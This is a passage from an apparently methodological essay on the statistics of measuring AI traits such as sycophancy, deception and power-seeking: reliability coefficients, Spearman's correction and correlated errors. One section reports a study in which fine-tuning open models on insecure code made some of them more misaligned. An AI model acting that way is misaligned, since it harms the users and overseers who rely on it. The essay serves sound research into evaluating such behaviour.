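Each of these coefficients covers only the noise from the parts of the test that researchers repeat. The generalizability coefficient combines the sources. Researchers estimate the variance components described in the previous section, decide which ones they want to measure, and count the rest as error:

generalizability coefficient = Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(error))

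A hypothetical test has 100 items, one judge, one answer per item and one training run per recipe. Its scores have a total variance of 42 squared percentage points, of which 15 come from recipes, 10 from seeds, 2 from item noise, 10 from generation noise and 5 from the judge treating variants differently.

| Coefficient | What changes between measurements | Error variance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
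| Retest correlation | Answers | 10 | 0.76 |
| Split-half or alpha | Answers and items | 12 | 0.71 |
| Generalizability, for an auditor | Answers, items and judge | 17 | 0.60 |
| Generalizability, for a developer | Answers, items, judge and training run | 27 | 0.36 |

A paper could report any of these four figures as "the reliability" of the test. The retest correlation is more than twice the value relevant to a developer choosing between recipes, so a reliability figure means little unless the paper states what the researchers repeated.

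The components also let researchers compare designs before running them. For the auditor, using 400 items would raise the coefficient from 0.60 to 0.76, while using three judges would raise it only to 0.65. The developer would reach 0.45 with 400 items but 0.52 with three training runs per recipe. To make these predictions, researchers need a pilot study that varies items, judges, answers and seeds.

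### The same test on a different set of models

As the invented power-seeking scores showed, reliability depends on the models as well as the test. If the error variance stays the same in a new set of models, then

new reliability = 1 − (old observed variance / new observed variance) × (1 − old reliability)

The 25-model study illustrates how large the effect might be. On its five-point deference scale, the models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.32 points, and the correlation between the two halves of the runs was 0.965. This implies generation noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 points in a 15-run score. If a researcher gave the same test to 25 fine-tunes of one base model, and the fine-tunes' true scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05 points, the reliability would be 0.41. Restoring it to 0.965 would take about forty times as many runs.

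A trait score that is reliable across commercial models from many developers may not be reliable across fine-tuned variants, so its reliability has to be estimated separately for those variants.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, left out Cronbach's alpha because it is unclear how to construct a proper sample of language models. They treated each of 17 models as an individual and measured how many of its answers stayed the same when they rephrased the items, reversed the answer options or changed the punctuation at the end of the prompt. Consistency was acceptable under small changes but dropped sharply when they reversed the options.

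That measure avoids the sampling problem, but it cannot replace reliability. If every model always chose "disagree", consistency would be perfect, but the test could not distinguish between the models. Consistency would be zero if a new wording raised every model's answer by one point, even though the ranking would not change. Jung and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to claims about language models in general. Researchers who fine-tune their own variants can specify the datasets, base models and settings they are sampling from, so alpha has a clear meaning for that population.

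### A reliability estimate from two training seeds

None of the empirical coefficients so far includes seed variance, because measuring it requires retraining. Schreiber and Goldstein provide enough data for a rough estimate. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each resulting model completed 240 sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the average score after secure code minus the average score after insecure code, so a positive number means insecure code made the model more misaligned.

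The paper reports effects for two seeds in eleven of the twelve models. It also lists separate training checkpoints for each seed, which indicates that the seeds apply to training and not just to answer sampling.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 |
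| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |

The two columns correlate at 0.92, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.70 to 0.98 because there are only eleven models. The point estimate suggests excellent reliability for a single training run, but without DeepSeek-V3.1 it falls to 0.80 and the interval widens to 0.35–0.95. That interval is consistent with a test that ranks models well and with one whose scores are mostly noise.

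Removing DeepSeek-V3.1 lowers the covariance between the columns, which estimates the true variance between models, from 1.48 to 0.60. The estimated noise variance of a single run also falls slightly, from 0.19 to 0.16. One model out of eleven therefore accounts for more than half of the true variance on which the reliability of 0.92 depends.

The correlation also does not reflect the difference in average effect between seed 100 (0.54) and seed 200 (1.02). The ICC is 0.89 for consistency and 0.84 for absolute agreement. The absolute-agreement ICC is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how large the effect will be in the next run, and not just which base models are most susceptible.

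Both seeds used the same prompts and the same judge, so even the 0.84 estimate does not account for item noise or stable judge bias. The estimate also describes differences between base models given the same training data, so a study that fine-tunes one base model on many datasets would need its own estimate.

Schreiber and Goldstein, who did not set out to measure reliability, conclude that emergent misalignment from insecure code is far from universal. Only two of the twelve open models showed a significant effect on both seeds, and three more showed it on one. The effect tended to be larger in bigger models, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models including GPT-4o, although they acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o may account for this. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping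 at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about writing insecure code.

The count of two models is less secure than it seems, because it depends on a significance threshold applied to each seed separately. Llama-3.1-70B had the fourth-largest effect on one seed and the third-largest on the other, but the paper classifies it as inconsistent because its p-value for seed 100 was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. The paper classifies Qwen3-235B as consistent, although its effect was smaller than Llama-3.1-70B's on seed 200 and almost the same on seed 100.

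## How far does unreliable measurement shrink a correlation, and can Spearman's correction restore it?

Random error shrinks a correlation by a predictable factor. If two trait tests each have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear, on average, as about 0.30. Anyone who knew both reliabilities could reverse the calculation and recover the 0.5. In practice, researchers must estimate the reliabilities, often from the same few dozen variants, and errors in those estimates can leave the corrected value further from the truth than the raw one.

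### The attenuation formula

Let the observed scores on two traits be X = T + E and Y = U + F, where T and U are the true scores and E and F are the errors. The covariance then has four parts:

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, U) + Cov(T, F) + Cov(E, U) + Cov(E, F)

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, the last three parts are zero and Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, U). Error therefore leaves the covariance unchanged, but it increases the variances. Since reliability is Var(T)/Var(X), the standard deviation of X equals the standard deviation of T divided by the square root of X's reliability, and the same holds for Y. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so

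observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

| Reliability of X | Reliability of Y | How a true correlation of 1 appears | How a true correlation of 0.5 appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The two covariance terms that pair an error with a true score are zero almost by definition, because the error averages zero for every variant, whatever its true level of either trait. But Cov(E, F) is zero only by assumption. The assumption fails if, for example, one judge scores both traits from the same answers, because an odd answer then shifts both scores. Correlated errors like these can create a correlation between the scores instead of shrinking it.

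The formula also requires the reliabilities and the correlation to come from the same population of variants. It is exact only for Pearson's r, but it is a close approximation for rank correlations when the scores are roughly normally distributed.

Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the same result and notes that adding observations does not remove the shrinkage. With reliabilities of 0.6, a study of a thousand variants would still estimate a true correlation of 0.50 as about 0.30, with a small margin of error.

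### Spearman's correction

Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, introduced the obvious remedy, which is to divide by the factor that caused the shrinkage:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Spearman was still a graduate student at the time. A history by the PMC Lab, a psychology research group, credits the paper with introducing the idea of reliability.

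Spearman (1910) defended the correction by arguing that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well two things were measured as on the things themselves. Batteries of trait tests raise this problem. Suppose sycophancy correlates at 0.40 with deception and at 0.25 with power-seeking, and the sycophancy and deception tests each have a reliability of 0.9, while the power-seeking test has a reliability of 0.3. The corrected correlations are 0.44 with deception and 0.48 with power-seeking, so sycophancy looked more closely tied to deception only because the power-seeking test was unreliable.

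Spearman acknowledged that the formula "has met with much opposition". An early objection was that corrected values can exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The algebra holds for a whole population, but researchers apply it to samples. If two traits have a true correlation of 0.9 and each test has a reliability of 0.6, the expected observed correlation is 0.54, and any observed correlation above 0.60 gives a corrected value over 1. With 30 variants, that would happen in about one study in three, even if the researchers knew the reliabilities exactly. A value above 1 can also mean that the two tests share errors, or that the researchers used too low a reliability.

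### The correction adds no information

Suppose a study of 30 variants finds a correlation of 0.30 between two tests, each with a reliability of 0.6. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.60. Spearman's correction divides the estimate and both ends of the interval by 0.6, which gives a correlation of 0.50 and an interval from about −0.11 to 0.99. The evidence against a correlation of zero is no stronger after the correction, and the p-value is still about 0.11.

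Spearman's correction removes almost all the bias caused by unreliable measurement, but it magnifies chance variation. If the true correlation is 0.5, the raw estimate is on average 0.20 too low. With 30 variants, its typical error (root mean square) is about 0.26, compared with about 0.28 for the corrected estimate. In this example, the corrected estimate is more accurate only with about 38 or more variants.

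These calculations treat the reliabilities as known. If the researchers estimated each one by retesting the same 30 variants, an estimate of 0.60 would have its own confidence interval, from about 0.31 to 0.79. Spearman's correction would raise the observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.38 if both reliabilities were at the top of that range, and to 0.98 if both were at the bottom.

The corrected correlation also depends on the choice of reliability coefficient. If both traits had tests like the hypothetical one used earlier to compare coefficients, correcting the same observed correlation of 0.30 would give four different values.

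| Reliability used | Value | Corrected correlation | Noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | 0.76 | 0.39 | Answers |
| Split-half | 0.71 | 0.42 | Answers and items |
| Generalizability, auditor | 0.60 | 0.50 | Answers, items and judge |
| Generalizability, developer | 0.36 | 0.83 | Answers, items, judge and training run |

The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the results estimate different quantities. The retest version, for instance, estimates the correlation between scores on these particular items as rated by this judge. The developer's figure of 0.83 is the least trustworthy, because each training run produces both trait scores, and a seed that happens to raise one trait may well raise the other.

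The reliability used in the correction must also be for the same number of measurements as the scores being correlated. If a single measurement of each trait has a reliability of 0.33, the average of three has a reliability of 0.60. Researchers who correlate three-measurement averages but divide by the single-measurement reliability would correct an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.90 instead of 0.50.

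Contreras reports both raw and corrected correlations for the 25 models that rated their own behaviour. For verbosity, self-ratings correlated at 0.40 with human ratings whose reliability was only 0.31, and the correction raises the correlation to 0.71. The raw interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so the corrected interval would run from about −0.3 to 1.2, which includes everything from a weak negative correlation to a perfect positive one.

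The correction is more useful for guardedness, where it helps explain a weak result. The human ratings of that trait had a reliability of 0.62, so a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of nearly 0.8. Contreras observed −0.14, which corrects to −0.18, and even the upper end of the interval, 0.16, corrects only to about 0.2. Noise in the ratings is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of agreement between models' self-reported caution and the caution people see in them.

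### Estimated reliabilities near zero

Dividing by an estimate is dangerous when the estimate may be close to zero. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) demonstrates this with CIFAR-100, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. The paper compares two scores for how difficult an image is for a neural network to learn. EL2N measures the size of the prediction error early in training, and dynamic uncertainty measures how much the probability assigned to the correct class fluctuates during training. Both scores change with the training seed. The images correspond to the variants in a trait study, and the seeds correspond to repeated tests.

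Within each class of about 500 images, Li and Ni averaged each score over two seeds, correlated the averages and applied Spearman's correction. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes. Several estimated reliabilities were near zero, and some were negative, down to −0.06. The largest corrected value, about 24,000, almost certainly comes from a safeguard in the calculation, which replaces any product of reliabilities below one-billionth with one-billionth so that it has a square root. Dividing by that square root multiplies the observed correlation by more than 31,000.

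Impossible values were particularly likely in this example. Estimates from the full set of images put the true correlation at around 0.9, so a small error could push the corrected value above 1. The two scores also came from the same training runs, so they shared some of their errors. Li and Ni use the 70 classes to illustrate the failure and do not offer the corrected values as estimates.

Estimating the correlation from one set of seeds and the reliabilities from another keeps a single unlucky run from affecting both, but it does not make the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the corrected value and the truth) finite. Li and Ni prove that this error is infinite even if one counts only the cases in which both estimated reliabilities are positive.

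The squared corrected value has an infinite average because its denominator contains the estimated reliability, which can fall arbitrarily close to zero. In a finite sample, the chance that the estimate lands in a narrow band just above zero is roughly proportional to the band's width. An estimate between 0.01 and 0.02 is about half as likely as one between 0.02 and 0.04, but it makes the squared value about twice as large, so the two bands add about the same amount to the average. Halving the band repeatedly gives infinitely many bands between 0.01 and zero, each adding a similar amount, so the total has no limit. Separate seeds make the observed correlation independent of the estimated reliabilities, but those estimates can still fall close to zero.

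The proof does not require normally distributed errors, but the infinite error matters less in practice than it sounds. The chance of an estimate near zero falls exponentially as the number of units grows. Researchers also would not publish an impossible correlation such as 24,000, and truncating every result to the range from −1 to 1 makes the error finite. The more serious problem for small studies is that the estimates remain poor even after truncation.

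### A rule for when to correct

Li and Ni propose a more cautious procedure called gated disattenuation. Researchers measure every unit several times on both scores. They then use an F-test to check whether each score's reliability is significantly above zero, normally at the 10 per cent level. The test divides the variation between units by the variation between repeats of the same unit. If either score fails, they report the raw correlation and say that they did not correct it. If both pass, they calculate an upper confidence bound for each reliability and divide the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the bounds. These bounds are larger than the reliability estimates used in Spearman's formula, so the correction is smaller.

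For 30 variants with three repeats each, the estimated reliability of the three-repeat average has to exceed about 0.32 to pass. An estimate of 0.60 has an upper bound of about 0.74, and correcting with that bound would raise an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.40 instead of 0.50. Even unlimited repeats would lower the threshold only to about 0.26, because 30 variants are too few to estimate precisely how much variants differ.

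The rule guarantees only that, if scores and errors are normally distributed, the corrected value has at least an 80 per cent chance of being no larger in magnitude than the value the true reliabilities would give. Li and Ni point out that the raw correlation also meets this condition, and they do not claim that their rule is the best available.

Their simulations show how much accuracy it gains. In the main set, the true correlation was 0.4, and each unit had three repeat measurements, whose average had a reliability of only 0.2. The table gives each method's mean squared error.

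| Units | Raw correlation | Spearman's correction, cut to ±1 | Gated rule | Runs in which the gated rule declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |

Adding more units hardly improves the raw correlation because nearly all its error is bias. When both measures have a reliability of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.4 appears on average as 0.08, so the squared bias is about 0.10. Spearman's correction removes this bias but multiplies chance variation by five. With 50 units, the observed correlation typically varies by about 0.14, which the correction increases to about 0.7 before the cut.

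For a study of a few dozen variants with tests this unreliable, the gated rule almost always returns the raw correlation, and Spearman's correction makes the error more than four times as large. In a separate set of runs with better tests (50 units and a reliability of 0.5), the gated rule had a slightly lower mean squared error than the raw correlation, 0.055 compared with 0.060. Spearman's formula still had the largest error, 0.090, even with reliabilities below 0.1 set to 0.1 and the result limited to between −1 and 1.

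How well each method works also depends on the true correlation. When it was zero, with 50 units and a reliability of 0.2, the raw correlation had an error of 0.02 and Spearman's correction had an error of 0.57, so two unrelated traits could easily have looked strongly related after correction. When it was 0.8, the raw correlation was far too low, with an error of 0.43, and the gated rule corrected too little to help much, with an error of 0.42. An alternative that uses simulated data sets to choose a minimum value for the reliabilities had an error of 0.29. Researchers do not know the true correlation in advance, so they cannot use it to choose a method.

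The results differ for large samples. When Li and Ni used all 50,000 images and took the two difficulty scores from different seeds, they corrected an observed correlation of 0.64 to 0.88. Spearman's formula gave 0.89 to 0.98 across twelve ways of assigning four seeds. The agreement is encouraging, though nobody knows the true value for real data. Trait studies will not have samples this large, because each additional unit is another fine-tuned model.

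### Differences that are not noise

Li and Ni also treat a difference between measurements as error if it comes from something that the reported result does not name, such as the exact wording of the instructions. They average over such differences. If the result names a setting, as in "two-shot accuracy", they analyse each version of the setting separately.

Li and Ni's example is ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 percentage points below Llama-3.2-3B when the prompt contained no solved examples, and 16.6 points above it when the prompt contained two. Across four benchmarks they found 16 reversals of this kind, and averaging the two settings would have produced a single winner in 15 of them. The ARC-Easy reversal depended on how the solved examples were formatted. When Li and Ni presented them as earlier turns in the conversation, Llama-3.2-3B no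 longer lost accuracy.

System prompts could cause the same problem in trait studies. Suppose sycophancy and power-seeking are correlated when the system prompt describes an autonomous agent, but not when it describes a customer-service assistant. Researchers who treat this difference as unreliability and apply Spearman's correction will get a correlation that describes neither setting.

A reliability near zero can also mean that the repeats did not measure the same thing. Li and Ni compared the internal features of image networks trained with different seeds and found that the average reliability of a single feature was 0.003, because the networks had arranged similar information along different axes. After they aligned the axes, reliability rose to 0.813 on images not used for the alignment. Alignment was a better solution than dividing by 0.003, which would have been meaningless. Researchers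 who derive trait scores from a model's internal activations could meet the same problem when they compare separately trained models.

### Correcting only one side

When researchers know one measure's reliability much better than the other's, they can correct for that measure alone. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) compares scores computed from people's language with standard clinical scales for depression and anxiety. It divides each correlation by the square root of only the clinical scale's reliability, because the reliability of the computed scores is uncertain and correcting for it too might inflate the correlation.

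This one-sided correction estimates how well the computed score, including its noise, tracks the true level of depression or anxiety. That is the right quantity for some purposes, such as when an auditor might want to use a cheap sycophancy test as a warning sign of power-seeking. The auditor cares about the model's real power-seeking but will have only the noisy sycophancy score, so the estimate should correct only for noise in the power-seeking test. With an observed correlation of 0.30 and a reliability of 0.6 for the power-seeking test, the one-sided estimate is 0.39.

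In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave 14 language models a student's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them predict the same student's answers to others, repeating this for 272 students. The larger models exaggerated the correlations between questionnaires. Noise in the students' answers may have weakened the human correlations and so explained the difference, so Hsu and colleagues applied Spearman's correction to the human correlations, using Cronbach's alpha. The correlations from models with at least 7 billion parameters were still 1.19 to 1.39 times as steep. Correcting the models' correlations too would normally have widened the gap, so leaving them uncorrected worked against the paper's conclusion. The paper notes that an earlier study by Liu and colleagues found corrected values near 1, so the question remains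 open.

### Split samples and latent-variable models

Split-sample methods build the correction into the design by using the two halves of each trait test directly. Call the half-scores X₁ and X₂ for one trait and Y₁ and Y₂ for the other. Then

corrected correlation = average of r(X₁, Y₂) and r(X₂, Y₁), divided by √(r(X₁, X₂) × r(Y₁, Y₂))

If the full tests have a reliability of 0.6, each half has a reliability of 0.43. A true correlation of 0.5 then gives cross-correlations of about 0.21, and dividing 0.21 by 0.43 recovers the 0.5. This method requires no separate reliability study. If the halves come from different training runs of the same recipe, errors specific to one run cannot inflate the cross-correlations.

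The denominator is still an estimate, however. Li and Ni tested a closely related method, which uses covariances between different repeats. With a reliability of 0.2 and 50 units, its mean squared error was 0.31, compared with 0.12 for the raw correlation. Its estimate was undefined or outside the range from −1 to 1 in about half of the runs, before they clipped values to that range. With 500 units, its error fell to 0.08, below the raw correlation's 0.11.

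*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2026) develops a split-sample correction for regressions that predict an outcome from a noisy score. The scores measure concepts from political science, such as ideology and political knowledge, which, like a model's traits, have no natural unit. Researchers therefore usually rescale the scores to a standard deviation of 1, which changes the size of the bias. Noise multiplies an ordinary regression slope by the reliability, but multiplies the slope on a rescaled score by only the square root of the reliability.

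Overlooking this leads to overcorrection. Instrumental variables, a common remedy for measurement error, would here use one half of the test to isolate the reliable part of the other. This method corrects for the larger bias even when the smaller one applies. With a true slope of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.6 for each half, ordinary regression gives 0.39 and instrumental variables give 0.65. Jerzak and Jessee use the correlation between the halves to remove the right amount of bias. In their applications, the correction changed some estimates by as much as 50 per cent and others hardly at all. They prove that the estimates converge on the true slope as the sample grows, but we can infer little from this about their accuracy with only 30 variants.

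They also warn against the method of composition, a popular way of carrying measurement uncertainty into a regression. Researchers draw many plausible sets of scores, run the regression on each set and average the results. Every draw contains extra noise, so the average slope shrinks further. Resampling each variant's answers and recalculating the trait correlation each time causes a similar problem. It adds roughly the original error variance a second time, so tests with a reliability of 0.6 behave as if their reliability were 0.43, and a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.21 instead of 0.30.

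A latent-variable model estimates the true scores and their correlation together from the individual answers. When the answers are yes or no, the model might assume that each variant has its own underlying rates of sycophancy and power-seeking, that the answers are random draws at those rates, and that the rates (on a suitable scale) follow a joint normal distribution across variants. The correlation is a parameter of this model, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The interval around its estimate reflects both the small number of variants and the noise in the answers.

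Jerzak and Jessee treat such joint estimation as the gold standard where feasible, but it requires explicit assumptions about how each answer arises. A Bayesian version also requires a prior distribution for the correlation, and that prior can dominate the result when there are only a few dozen variants. Li and Ni did not include a full model of this kind in their simulations, so they did not test its accuracy at low reliability.

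### Which correlation to report

Every report should include the raw correlation, with its confidence interval, the number of variants and the reliability of each test. Any significance test of whether the correlation differs from zero should also use the raw value, since correcting it cannot strengthen the evidence. The raw correlation is also the relevant one for an auditor who will make predictions from equally noisy scores.

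A corrected correlation is worth adding to the raw one when the question is about the traits themselves, or when a study compares pairs of traits whose tests differ in reliability. Both reliabilities should be clearly above zero, and the report should state which sources of noise they cover. The confidence interval should account for uncertainty in the reliabilities. Li and Ni recommend Fieller's interval, which included the true correlation in at least 95 per cent of their simulations. At a reliability of 0.2, its average width was about 1.9, almost the entire range from −1 to 1. When the interval is that wide, the report should give only the raw correlation and note that the tests are too unreliable to correct.

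Reporting only the corrected value is hard to justify, because readers couldn't tell how much of a correlation of 0.71 came from the data and how much from dividing by a small number. With a few dozen variants, improving the tests is usually safer than improving the formula. Raising both reliabilities from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the expected raw correlation in the example from 0.30 to 0.45, and a correction would then change it only slightly.

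## When does measurement error create a correlation instead of shrinking it?

The attenuation formula holds only if the errors in two trait scores are uncorrelated. Correlated errors contribute to the observed correlation, so two unrelated traits can look related, and Spearman's correction then makes the false correlation larger. In *The Assumption of a Reliable Instrument and Other Pitfalls to Avoid*, Nimon, Zientek and Henson (2012) list the belief that measurement error always weakens correlations as a common mistake about reliability.

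### The formula with correlated errors

With X = T + E and Y = U + F as before, the covariance of the scores is now Cov(T, U) + Cov(E, F). Error makes up a share of 1 − reliability of each score's variance, so dividing by the two standard deviations gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y) + error correlation × √((1 − reliability of X) × (1 − reliability of Y))

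If two unrelated traits are measured by tests that each have a reliability of 0.6, and the tests' errors correlate at 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Testing more variants would only make this false correlation look more certain.

When both tests have the same reliability, the observed correlation is a weighted average of the true correlation and the error correlation. The table uses a reliability of 0.6 for both tests.

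| True correlation | Error correlation | Observed | After Spearman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Kelly (2007), in *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data*, gives an equivalent formula and concludes that errors correlated in the same direction as the true relationship inflate it. This is true relative to independent errors, but the observed correlation can still be lower than the true one. With a true correlation of 0.5 and an error correlation of 0.2, the observed correlation would be 0.38. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, work out when the observed correlation is too high, too low or of the wrong sign. For equally reliable tests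 and positive correlations, their condition for inflation is that the error correlation exceeds the true one.

They also give a corrected formula, which amounts to subtracting the error term before dividing by the reliabilities. In the example of unrelated traits, this gives (0.20 − 0.20)/0.6 = 0, the true value. Researchers need an estimate of the error correlation to use the formula, and an ordinary reliability study of each test does not provide one.

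### How two scores come to share errors

Measurement error creates a correlation most directly when both traits are scored on the same answers. Suppose a judge marks each of a variant's 100 answers for sycophancy and for deception. Each trait appears in 20 per cent of the answers, and both appear in 12 per cent, compared with the 4 per cent expected if the marks were independent. Within this variant, the two marks correlate at (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5. A sample that happens to contain more sycophantic answers than is typical for the variant will therefore tend to contain more deceptive ones too, and the errors in the two scores also correlate at 0.5.

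The variants' long-run rates of flattery and deception may still be unrelated. If those rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, 100 answers per variant give a reliability of about 0.6, and the study will produce the false correlation of 0.20. The overlap within answers is real, but it doesn't show that the two traits are correlated across variants, which is what the study is meant to measure.

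A judge who must give each answer a single label makes unrelated traits look negatively correlated, because an answer labelled sycophantic cannot also be labelled deceptive. If each label applies to 20 per cent of answers, the errors correlate at −0.25, and unrelated traits would appear to correlate at −0.10. Saccenti and colleagues describe a similar problem in the laboratory, where software divides one signal between two overlapping peaks, so overestimating one substance means underestimating the other.

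To keep the errors in two trait scores from being correlated, researchers can score the traits on different answers. If a variant answers every prompt ten times, they might use five answers for sycophancy and the other five for deception.

Sampling fresh answers does not remove item noise. If both traits are scored on the same ten prompts, four of them medical, a variant that behaves unusually badly on medical questions will score too high on both. Using different prompts for each trait fixes this. A shared system prompt or answer format can have the same effect even when each trait has its own prompts, so these should vary too.

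Seed variance is another shared error for a developer comparing recipes, because both trait scores come from a single run. In the earlier illustration, recipes contributed 60 per cent of the variance, and seeds and testing 20 per cent each. If the two traits' recipe averages are uncorrelated but each seed shifts both traits equally, the errors correlate at 20/40 = 0.5 and the observed correlation is again 0.20. Removing all the testing noise would raise the observed correlation to 20/80 = 0.25, because seed effects would make up more of the variance.

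The developer should therefore measure sycophancy in one run and deception in another run of the same recipe. The two measurements should also use different prompts, since a recipe may produce the same weakness on medical questions every time. When Li and Ni took both image-difficulty scores from the same seeds, where the errors correlated at 0.28, their corrected estimate was 0.94, up from 0.88 with separate seeds. Shared errors would be expected to raise the estimate, but different choices of separate seeds changed it by about as much.

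An auditor should not split seeds, because seed effects are part of the correlation across individual models. A shift that all fine-tunes share regardless of their data does not affect a correlation across them, though it can distort comparisons of spillover.

Shared error can also arise from subtraction. Suppose researchers measure several variants at three checkpoints during training, and their true sycophancy does not change. The error in the second score is added to the change from the first checkpoint to the second and subtracted from the change from the second to the third. The two changes will therefore correlate at −0.5 across variants, as if rises tended to reverse themselves. Li and Ni simulated a similar problem with noisy readings of moving points. Estimates from one set of readings missed the true persistence of the movement by 0.44 on average, while pairing two independent sets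 reduced the error to 0.0007.

### The cross-split estimate, step by step

The split-sample formula from the previous section removes shared errors if the data are split correctly. Suppose the true correlation is 0.30, each full test has a reliability of 0.6, and the errors correlate at 0.5 because the judge scored both traits on the same answers. The ordinary correlation would be 0.38, and Spearman's formula would wrongly raise it to 0.63.

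1. Divide each variant's answers at random into halves 1 and 2. Score both traits on both halves, which gives X₁, X₂, Y₁ and Y₂. Each half-test has a reliability of 0.43.
2. Correlate X₁ with Y₂ across variants, then X₂ with Y₁, and average the two results. The errors come from different answers, so only the true correlation contributes, and the expected value is 0.43 × 0.30 = 0.13.
3. Correlate X₁ with X₂, and Y₁ with Y₂. Both have an expected value of 0.43.
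4. Divide the average from step 2 by the square root of the product of the two correlations from step 3. The result is 0.13/0.43 = 0.30.

Researchers remove errors from shared prompts by dividing the prompts instead of the answers. They remove errors from shared runs by using a separate training run, with its own prompts, for each half. Steps 2 to 4 stay the same.

Comparing correlations within and across halves helps check for shared error. In this example, the expected correlation between X₁ and Y₁, which come from the same half, is 0.41, compared with 0.13 across halves. Dividing the difference by 0.57, the proportion of a half-test's variance due to error, gives the error correlation of 0.5. If the same-half and cross-half correlations are close, the traits share little error of the kind that the split removes.

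*Identification of relevant performance indicators in round-robin tournaments* (2020) applies the same idea to football leagues, where every team plays every other team twice. It correlates one statistic from one half of the season with another statistic from the other half, so the luck of a particular match cannot affect both. *Accounting for Experimental Noise* estimates how closely protein levels in yeast follow the corresponding RNA levels, and it combines all four pairings of the repeated measurements. This uses more of the data and is safe when the noise in the protein measurements is independent of the noise in the RNA measurements. In a trait study, pairing scores from the same half would bring the shared error back.

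The corrected estimate is less precise. With 100 variants, a single cross-half correlation of 0.13 has a standard error of about 0.10, and dividing by 0.43 increases the standard error to about 0.23. Researchers who only want to know whether two traits are related can stop after step 2 and test the average cross-half correlation.

### Response bias in 56 language models

Splitting a test removes only errors that differ between the halves. A lasting habit that raises a model's scores on both traits will appear in every half. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured one such habit, a tendency to answer towards one end of a scale regardless of the question.

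They gave 56 chat models, 46 of them open and 10 proprietary, a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each item went into a fresh conversation, with sampling noise switched off. They described the answer x of model i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ_i is the model's level of the trait, b_i is its response bias and ε_ij is noise. The key k_j is +1 for forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates the trait, and −1 for reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates its opposite. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

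Before any reverse scoring, a model's average answer is θ + b on the forward items and 2m − θ + b on the reverse items, apart from noise. The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction, so their covariance across models is Var(b) − Var(θ). A negative correlation between the averages means that the models (or people) differ more in the trait than in bias, and a positive one means the reverse.

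The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in a reference sample of 20,993 people, but from 0.61 to 0.81 across the 56 models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but without them the correlations still ranged from 0.55 to 0.74.

These correlations also give the share of variance due to bias. With many items per trait, noise in the averages is negligible. If trait and bias are also unrelated across models, both averages have a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b), and the share due to bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the averages. The share is 81 to 90 per cent for the models and 9 to 16 per cent for people. The sign of the correlation doesn't depend on trait and bias being unrelated, because any covariance between them cancels out. The conclusion that bias accounts for most of the variance among the models is therefore firmer than the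 exact percentages.

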